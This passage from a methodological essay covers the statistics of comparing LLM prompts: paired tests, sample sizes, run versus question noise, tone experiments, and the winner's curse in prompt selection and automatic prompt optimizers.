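In Kim and colleagues' comparison on AQuA-RAT, adding a role corrected 40 wrong answers and made 35 correct ones wrong. The gain is 2.0 points with a margin of ±6.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 8.6. Ignoring the fact that both prompts answered the same questions would widen the margin to ±8.7.

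McNemar's test turns the disagreements into a p-value, the chance of a split at least this lopsided if neither prompt is better. In that case each disagreement is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either prompt. When f is larger than b, the exact version of the test is:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{f+b}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{f+b}$$

Suppose the new prompt fixes seven answers and breaks none. If each change were a coin toss, the chance that all seven would favor the new prompt would be 1/128. Doubling this to include the equally extreme result in the other direction gives 2/128, or 0.0156, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the number of questions in the test, so this result is equally strong evidence of a difference on a test of 50 questions, where the gain is 14 percentage points, and on a test of 500, where it is 1.4.

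One broken answer makes the evidence much weaker. If the new prompt fixes seven answers and breaks one, p = 0.070, and it would need to fix eight to bring p back below 0.05. A net gain of seven could also come from 12 fixed and five broken (p = 0.14) or from 27 fixed and 20 broken (p = 0.38).

Readers can't run this test on a study that reports only the two averages. Kong and colleagues' plain teacher role got nine more answers right than no role. If the role corrected nine wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, p is 0.004. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 31, which is about as much change as Kim and colleagues found on the same questions, p is 0.34.

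The exact test is slightly too cautious when there are few disagreements. Chandrahas uses it for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation above that. For tests of 15 to 100 questions, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts half the probability of the observed result. With seven answers fixed and none broken, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.0078.

### How many questions a small gain takes

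The calculation can also run in reverse, to find how many questions a researcher needs before starting. Miller gives a general formula. With one run per question, it reduces to:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gain to detect and d is the share of questions on which the two prompts' results differ. The z values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). The square of their sum is 7.85.

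Take a gain of 2 points when 10% of the answers differ, so that the new prompt fixes 6% of the answers and breaks 4%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950 questions. Other cases come out like this:

| True gain | 10% of answers differ | 30% of answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 questions | 23,540 questions |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 |

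Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The right-hand column is more realistic for AQuA-RAT, where adding a role changed nearly a third of the results in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Without pairing, detecting a 2-point gain at around 70% accuracy would take about 8,200 questions for each prompt.

These numbers also limit what a null result can show. Basil and colleagues found no reliable gain from expert personas on most models, but the intervals for their largest effects extend about six to seven points either side, so a study of that size would usually miss a true gain of two points. Their result rules out gains large enough to make an expert role an obvious choice, but not small ones.

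### Question noise and run noise

Basil and colleagues ran every question 25 times per prompt. Extra runs reduce run noise, the variance between runs, but not question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Another equally good set of questions might have suited one of the prompts better.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of question noise without run noise. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each model gives the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the two-question gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

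Meincke and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt's wording can vary widely between questions. They asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with the opening "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". One prompt was 61 percentage points more accurate on one question, and the other was 63 points more accurate on another. Over the full set, there was no significant difference. A smaller test containing only one of those two questions could easily have made one prompt look better.

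Miller's formula shows how much extra runs can help. Suppose a prompt has its own fixed chance of being right on each of 198 questions, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest gain a study has an 80% chance of detecting. The two columns differ in how closely the two prompts agree on which questions are hard.

| Runs per question | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
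|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 2.6 |

For one and ten runs, Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points, which differ from the values in the first column because of an error in that paper's worked example. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.

The first ten runs help a lot, and the next 90 add little. Repeated runs are most useful when the two prompts are very similar, because pairing then removes most of the question noise, and most of what remains is run noise. Wang found this pattern in data from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison needed a gap of 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging over runs. Either method alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together to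 between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run noise instead of averaging over repeated runs. In the example above, the variance of a single result is 1/4, of which 1/12 is question noise and 1/6 is run noise. At temperature zero, a model always gives its likelier answer to a true-or-false question, so its chance of answering each question correctly becomes 0 or 1. The run noise disappears, but the question noise rises to 1/4. The total variance for one run is the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

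Whether question noise matters depends on the claim. In *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in a test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider pool of similar questions. Its analysis of GPQA Diamond shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a role improves answers to physics questions is about generalized accuracy, so question noise matters.

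### A politeness effect worth two questions

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) shows how the two kinds of noise get confused. Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT's research tool write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite prompts and 84.8% with the very rude ones.

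The four-point gap is two questions out of 50. The paired t-test comparing the ten very polite scores with the ten very rude ones still gave a p-value that rounds to zero, because the scores hardly changed between runs. The very polite prompts always scored between 80% and 82%, and the very rude ones between 82% and 86%. The test therefore suggests that GPT-4o would do better on these 50 questions with the very rude wording if someone ran them again soon. It can't show that rudeness would help on new questions, because all ten runs used the same 50.

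Suppose the very rude wording fixed exactly two answers in every run and broke none, which is the simplest way to get this gap. McNemar's exact test on one run then gives p = 0.5, and the Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired right-or-wrong results, extends from −3.6 to +11.3 points. With one run of 50 questions, a gap must be at least 12 points to be significant on McNemar's test, which requires at least six answers fixed and none broken.

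Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment on the same 50 questions and added 570 from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects. A third paper, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used the 570 questions again, with new wordings for each tone and an instruction to reason step by step. These are GPT-4o's scores, each averaged over ten runs:

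| Tone | 50 questions, 2025 | Same 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions | 570 questions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 87.8 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

The steady rise from polite to rude appears only in the first column. On the original questions, the advantage of very rude over very polite fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. The questions were the same, so something else changed between the two experiments, perhaps the settings or the version of the model that OpenAI was serving. Ten runs made close together don't capture that kind of variation either.

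The risk of relying on a small test set is even clearer with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It gave the same answers in all ten runs, so the nine repeats added no information. On the 50 questions, it scored 92% with the very rude prompts and 84% with the neutral ones, a gap of four questions. On the 570 MMLU questions, it scored 3.9 points lower with the very rude prompts than with the neutral ones. Dobariya and Kumar applied McNemar's test to this model's results on individual questions and found the drop significant (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons).

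As with expert personas, testing one wording on many questions shows little about threats in general. In the second paper, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score on the 570 questions by 11 points compared with the neutral prompt. In the third, which used a different threat and an instruction to reason, the threatening prompt scored half a point above neutral.

### Resampling whole questions

A study with many runs per question needs a margin of error that includes question noise. One way to get it is the cluster bootstrap. For a test of 50 questions with ten runs under each of two prompts, it works like this:

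1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, take all 20 of its answers.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the two prompts on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

All of a question's answers need to be drawn together. Drawing them individually would treat each prompt's 500 answers as independent, which gives a margin of ±3.4 points for a prompt with 82% accuracy. If the model answers each question the same way every time, there are only 50 independent answers, and the margin is ±10.6 points.

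The same applies to any questions that come in groups. Miller analyzed results from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so the correct standard error was three times what the ordinary formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to several paraphrases of one question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

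The bootstrap has its own weakness on small tests because it can only resample the questions it has, and 20 or 50 questions may contain none of the unusual cases that would widen the interval. Arawjo simulated many kinds of results and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case below 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong results, no bootstrap method's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, even at 100 questions. Keeping answers grouped by question fixes the false precision from repeated runs, but doesn't make up for having few questions.

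### Eight prompts and 20 support tickets

Arawjo also measured how often a small test leads a developer to the wrong prompt. The task was to sort customer support tickets into categories with Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model. The eight prompts included a bare instruction, a role prompt, prompts with worked examples and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Arawjo ran all of them on 120 tickets, treated those results as the truth, and drew thousands of smaller samples to see what a developer with fewer tickets would have concluded.

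With 20 tickets, a developer who chose the highest-scoring prompt would have picked one worse than the best in 43% of the samples. In the sample Arawjo prints, the bare instruction scored 50% and the role prompt 55%, a difference of one ticket. The 95% interval for the role prompt is 34% to 74%.

Common kinds of error bars didn't solve the problem. Bars of one standard error almost always overlapped, so the developer couldn't use them to choose between prompts. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true value in only 88% of samples.

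Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, uses wider intervals and adjusts them for the 28 possible pairs of prompts. With 20 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of samples, along with about two of the other seven, and never ruled out the best.

Eighty questions are too few for most purposes. It is easy to rule out the worst of eight prompts if it is much worse than the rest, but choosing between the best two may take thousands of questions. The 120 tickets also stand in for all possible tickets, and a sample of 80 may contain most of the 120, which makes the sample look more reliable than 80 new tickets from real customers would be.

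### What counts as getting a question right

So far, the score has been the average share of right answers. A researcher with many runs per question can also count a question as passed only if the model gets it right often enough. Meincke and colleagues set three thresholds for their 100 runs per question: right every time, at least 90% of the time, and at least 51% of the time. Basil and colleagues used the same kinds of thresholds for their 25 runs.

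Which prompt ranks higher can depend on the rule. In this invented example, both prompts average 60% accuracy over 25 runs. The steady prompt is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The erratic prompt is right three times out of four on 80% of the questions and never right on the others.

| Rule | Steady prompt | Erratic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
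| Right in all 25 runs | 60% | 0.1% |
| Right in at least 23 | 60% | 2.6% |
| Right in at least 13 | 60% | 79.7% |

Real prompts can differ in the same way. Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt that specified the format of the answer with one that began "Please answer the following question". These are the leads of the formatted prompt, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Rule | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
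|---|---|---|
| Right in all 100 runs | +14.6 (8.1 to 21.2) | +7.1 (1.5 to 12.6) |
| Right in at least 90 | +9.1 (3.5 to 14.6) | +6.6 (1.0 to 12.6) |
| Right in at least 51 | −3.0 (−9.1 to 3.5) | 0.0 (−6.6 to 6.6) |

The formatted prompt scores clearly higher under the strictest rule but no higher under the loosest. Politeness probably isn't the cause, since the "Please" prompt scored about the same as a neutral prompt without the format instruction. The format instruction may have made the model's answers more consistent, or only made them easier for the scoring program to read. Either effect would matter a great deal when one failure in 100 runs means the question is marked wrong.

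The strict rule, which passes a question only if the model answers it correctly in all 100 runs, also makes comparisons with guessing misleading. A model that guessed among four options would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so its score would almost certainly be zero. Meincke and colleagues found that neither model scored significantly above 25% under this rule and describe that as no better than a random guess, but passing more than a quarter of the questions is far better than guessing.

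The best rule depends on how people will use the answers. Average accuracy suits a user who asks once. The 51% rule roughly suits a system that takes a vote, although the right answer can win a vote among four options with less than half the votes. The strictest rule suits tasks that can't tolerate errors, but its scores depend on the number of runs. If a model has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, it has a 60% chance of getting 25 out of 25 runs right, but only a 13% chance of getting 100 out of 100 right.

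## Picking the best of many prompts

Developers usually try many prompts and keep the one that scores highest on the development set. On average that score is too high, an effect called the winner's curse, because the top prompt usually comes first partly by being better and partly by luck.

### Twenty equally good personas

Suppose a developer writes 20 personas, all of which make a model right on exactly 70% of questions, and tests each on the same 50. The best score will be well above 70%. Its expected value is roughly:

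$$\text{expected best score} \approx p + \kappa_K \cdot \mathrm{SE} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here p is the true accuracy and SE is the standard error of one score, which is 6.5 points for 50 questions. κ is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.87 when K is 20. ρ is the correlation between two personas' results on the same questions. If the true accuracy is 70% and the personas' errors are independent, the best of 20 personas will score about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5 = 82%. If ρ is 0.8, it will score about 75%.

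Correlation helps because an easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together, which doesn't put any persona ahead of the others. This table gives the number of points that luck adds to the best score when every prompt is truly 70% accurate:

| Prompts tried | 50 questions, ρ = 0 | 50 questions, ρ = 0.8 | 200 questions, ρ = 0.8 | 1,000 questions, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 × 0.62 = 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
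| 20 | 12.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Real prompts do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. If the true accuracies have standard deviation s, and e is the noise that separates the prompts (SE × √(1 − ρ)), the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is:

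$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Suppose the 20 personas' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points, and ρ is 0.8, so e is 2.9. The winner will score about 76.6% on the development set, but only a third of its lead over the average is real, and it will score about 72.1% on new questions. It is still worth choosing because it beats a persona picked at random by two points, but reporting 76.6% would overstate its accuracy. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, the real share of the lead was between 1% and 51%.

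### Two winners that didn't last

Ji scored the three-role judging panel on a development set of 24 examples before and after rewriting its role prompts. The original panel got 15 right. Two rewritten versions, one that started with the skeptic's prompt and one that started with the domain expert's, each got 16. On 120 held-out examples, the skeptic version scored 59.2%, the domain expert version 50.8%, and the original 53.3%. The development scores did not show that one version was better than the original and the other worse.

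The better version gained 5.8 points (p = 0.0156 on McNemar's test), but Ji had tried seven alternatives on the same 120 examples. Correcting for all seven raises the p-value to about 0.11. The original panel's score also varied by about 3.3 points, or four examples, when Ji reran it.

A replication on a second panel of 120 examples gave a gain of 5.0 points (p = 0.031). This is better evidence than the first result because Ji tested one version chosen beforehand instead of picking among seven. The improvement may well be real, though Ji calls it exploratory.

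Nitarach, whose mixed prompts for olympiad problems gave no clear gain, also tried a "code-first" prompt. It solved 41 of 50 problems in its first run, while the original prompt averaged 39.3. Two reruns solved 38 and 34, lowering its average to 37.7.

The first score of 41 was not surprising, because it was the highest first score among 13 changes that Nitarach tried to the prompts, the temperature or the number of attempts on the larger model. The original prompt's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so if none of the changes had an effect, the best of 13 first scores would still be about 42 on average. Nitarach's own best result, a 42 that the paper compares with the winning scores of earlier competitions, is also the highest of many scores. It comes from 21 runs of the original prompt, and a user running that prompt should expect about 39.

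### Optimizers make the same choice over and over

Automatic prompt optimizers revise prompts in a loop, without a developer. A language model proposes new versions of a prompt, often after reading some of the current version's wrong answers. The program scores the new versions on a development set (called a validation set in most papers), keeps the best and repeats the process. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published optimizers either fit this template or depart from it in an identifiable component.

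Each round of prompt optimization is another chance to accept a worse prompt because of noise. If a rewrite is truly five points worse than the current prompt, and the difference is measured with a standard error of five points, the rewrite will look better about one time in six. In those cases its apparent gain averages 2.6 points, and the optimizer logs it as an improvement.

However, a prompt selected because of a lucky score is harder for later rewrites to beat on the same questions, so the luck doesn't simply add up from round to round. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data fit it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

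A rising score in the log is therefore weak evidence that the prompts are improving. Acharya and colleagues prove that the leading score in their optimizer never falls, because the optimizer scores each prompt once, stores the result and never drops the leader. This guarantee would hold even if every rewrite were useless. They note that the final development score is biased upward and report results on a separate test set.

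Hu and Tang measured the bias directly. They had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four new versions per round, on TREC (sorting questions by type), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) and GSM8K. They also scored the prompts on 600 held-out questions. The final development score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 development questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

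They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used optimizer in which a model reflects on failures and rewrites the prompt. These are its gains over the starting prompt with 16 development questions and Qwen3.5-4B answering:

| Task | Gain on the development set | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | +38.8 | +19.2 |
| Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | +6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so they don't have this bias. But a developer who runs the tool would see the middle column in its log.

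More development questions made GEPA's reported results more accurate, to within three points at 256 questions, but didn't reliably produce better prompts. For the same number of calls, the small set allowed about ten times as much searching. On TREC, more questions did help MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of instructions. Its real gain rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256.

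Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, calculated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed before the question, on a model called DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each run they simulated an optimizer whose candidates were all no better than the starting prompt, and recorded the best candidate's apparent gain. The scoring measure differs between rows:

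| Optimizer and test | Questions | Candidates | Typical gain from luck | Development gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA (reading) | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, competition mathematics | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, competition mathematics | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

Only the last gain was clearly larger than chance would produce, and only that gain carried over to the test set. However, comparing a gain with chance isn't a reliable rule. On a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the development score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

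In other studies, prompts lost less of their gain on new data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the development set and 5.2 on the test set. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on only 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. Optimizers often find better prompts, especially when the starting prompt is a single plain sentence.

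### Does checking the candidates help?

Some optimizers adopt each rewrite without scoring it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, compared this "naive" selection with "validated" selection, in which the optimizer writes three versions, scores them on 50 questions and adopts the best only if it beats the current prompt. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and on arithmetic problems with invented operators.

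Across eight kinds of optimizer on each test, validated selection gave no significant improvement. But validated runs use many more calls, so the researchers ran only five of each, compared with 30 naive runs. Even if validation had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), each comparison had only an 18% chance of detecting it, and the chance that at least one of the eight would detect it was 79%. The result is some evidence against a large benefit across all eight optimizers, but little evidence about any one optimizer or about smaller benefits.

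A follow-up on the logic puzzles had 40 naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates from one to five, which gave it 83% power. Choosing the best of five rewrites clearly beat naive selection (p = 0.0014), but checking a single rewrite and rejecting it if it did worse gave no clear improvement (p = 0.44). The benefit here came mainly from having more candidates, which evidently differed enough that testing on 50 questions could identify a good one.

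A held-out set protects against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck, but not against choosing one that relies on a shortcut that works on the whole collection. One of the best prompts for the puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer and an instruction never to settle for "unknown". A few of the puzzles can't be solved, but Claude answered "unknown" far too often, so the instruction raised its score. The test puzzles came from the same collection, so the instruction worked on them too.

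Melcer and colleagues found little sign that optimizers memorize their training questions. After 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same as after the first ten. Training on deliberately wrong answers usually did no harm, probably because the optimizers mostly learned general advice about format and persistence.

### Choosing among 50 prompts for psychological texts

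Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They wanted a model to label texts as expressing gratitude, positive meaning making (finding some good in a bad experience) or negative core beliefs. For each label, they built 50 prompts by randomly combining definitions, instructions and coding rules, then picked the one with the best F1 score on about 250 training texts. They had roughly 800 texts per label and split the rest between a development set and a test set.

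The choice of prompt made a large difference. For negative core beliefs with GPT-5.4, the best prompt scored 0.83 on the development set and the worst scored 0.55. This gap did not shrink on new texts, though it would have if it were due to luck. Anglin and colleagues conclude that overfitting may not be a concern but uncertainty is, because individual scores moved noticeably in both directions from one set to the next. The best prompt beat the median prompt in five of six combinations of label and model, but the difference was significant in only two.

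The uncertainty produced something like a winner's curse at the next stage. The researchers used the development set to compare further techniques, including personas, which added only about 0.01 to F1 on average. For each label they kept the best of 36 combinations of prompt, technique and model. The three winners scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91 on the development set and 0.92, 0.85 and 0.85 on the test set. The drops are within the margins of error, but all three are in the direction expected when winners are chosen by their development scores. Luck can decide the winner among close competitors, but it is unlikely to produce a gap as wide as 0.55 to 0.83.

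### A held-out set, used once

Scoring the chosen prompt on a held-out set removes selection bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model's weights don't change and it can't learn the questions, because choosing a prompt by its score biases that score.

The test set can be used only once. If a developer scores ten prompts on it and keeps the best, it becomes a second development set, as Ji's 120 examples did. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which covers prompts for detecting toxic comments in several languages, the best candidate on the test data appeared to score 2.1 points higher than the one the optimizer had returned. After correction for having picked the best, the difference was −0.1 points.

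Estimating a prompt's gain without bias requires labelled questions that the search did not use. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 such questions removed the average bias. This took 128 extra calls, a tenth of the number used in the search itself. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, as much as a typical gain. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

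Making the optimizer stricter didn't work in Hu and Tang's experiments. Choosing a prompt on half the development questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below keeping the top scorer, a difference that could be chance. Requiring a significant result on McNemar's test before each change lowered TREC scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes, because the rule also rejected real improvements. A held-out set gives an honest score for the chosen prompt but doesn't improve the choice.

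### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If 20 useless prompts each get an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With seven alternatives, Ji's p-value of 0.0156 becomes 0.11, and the rewritten panel would have needed nine corrected answers instead of seven, with none spoiled, to stay below 0.05.

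Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is less strict. It sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, Bonferroni accepts two results and Holm accepts three. Holm wouldn't have helped Ji, since the smallest p-value still gets the full multiplier.

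Either correction makes real gains harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, Bonferroni requires about 1.9 times as many questions for the same 80% power. Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict when all the prompts answer the same questions, and recommends alternatives such as the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the overlap between comparisons and needs at least 30 questions.

Making fewer comparisons also helps. Arawjo's example of eight models with five prompts each gives 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs, but a developer who only wants to know which combinations beat the current one needs 39 comparisons. The count has to include prompts that the developer tried and dropped. Correcting for multiple comparisons applies only to the claim that a prompt is better, and does not make the winner's score any less inflated.

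### More questions for the leaders

Testing every prompt on the same number of questions wastes model calls on bad prompts. According to *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024), on some datasets this approach must evaluate at least 90% of all prompt-question pairs to identify the best prompt reliably. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) introduced an early prompt optimizer and treated prompt selection as the known statistical problem of finding the best of several options with a limited number of trials.

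Successive halving is a simple solution. With 16 prompts and 1,600 calls, an equal split gives each prompt 100 questions. Halving spends 400 calls in each of four rounds:

| Round | Prompts left | New questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 |

By then, each of the two finalists has been tested on 375 questions, which cuts the standard error of its score from 4.6 points to 2.4 at 70% accuracy. The method saves calls but needs 375 labelled questions, compared with 100 for the equal split.

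It can also drop the best prompt early, as *GAAPO* (2025) points out. If one prompt is 75% accurate and the other 15 are 70% accurate, with independent errors, the best one has roughly a 30% chance of falling in the bottom half after 25 questions. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) reduces this risk by running several schedules, some starting with many prompts and few questions and others with few prompts and many questions. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), on the software that surrounds an agent, keeps the current version in every round as a common reference, which would suit prompts too. The finalist still needs to be scored on new questions, since it was selected partly for its high scores in earlier rounds.

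### Reruns and the spread

Rerunning the winning prompt is the easiest check. Two reruns overturned Nitarach's code-first result, using two of the 42 submissions the competition allowed. But reruns reduce only the random variation between runs, so they can't show whether the questions happened to suit the prompt.

Reporting the spread over all the prompts requires no extra model calls. The median score of 20 personas estimates what a user gets from writing a reasonable persona, and the range shows how much the wording matters. The best persona's score estimates what a user gets after searching with labelled questions, but only if that score comes from a held-out set.

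### Combining the candidates instead of choosing

A majority vote over all 20 personas removes the need to pick one, so the vote's score carries no selection bias if the developer fixed the set of personas in advance. Voting makes most sense when the personas are about equally accurate, which is also when choosing among them gains least. It requires 20 calls for every later question, while a search makes its calls only once. A few much weaker prompts can make the vote less accurate than the best single prompt.

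Giving better prompts more weight is the obvious fix, but it requires estimating each prompt's accuracy. If the 20 equal personas from the earlier example answer 50 questions with independent errors, the luckiest will score about 82% and the unluckiest about 58%. The log-odds rule then gives the first almost five times the weight of the second, though they are equally good.

This does limited harm to the vote, which behaves like about 18 equal votes instead of 20. The harm is greater if the developer searches for the weights that score highest on those 50 questions, because that means choosing among a huge number of possible ensembles, and the winner's curse applies in full. Choosing which prompts to include has the same problem. Dipper, for example, judged the accuracy of its prompts on only 20 questions, where the standard error is about 11 points at 50% accuracy. This may be why its nine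 most accurate prompts did little better than a random draw that favored accurate ones.

With few labels, a developer can pull the prompts' estimated accuracies toward the average before computing weights. In the example where the personas' true accuracies vary by two points, only a third of any measured lead is real, so a persona that scored six points above the average should count as two points above it. With 50 questions and similar prompts, this makes the weights so close to equal that an unweighted vote is easier.
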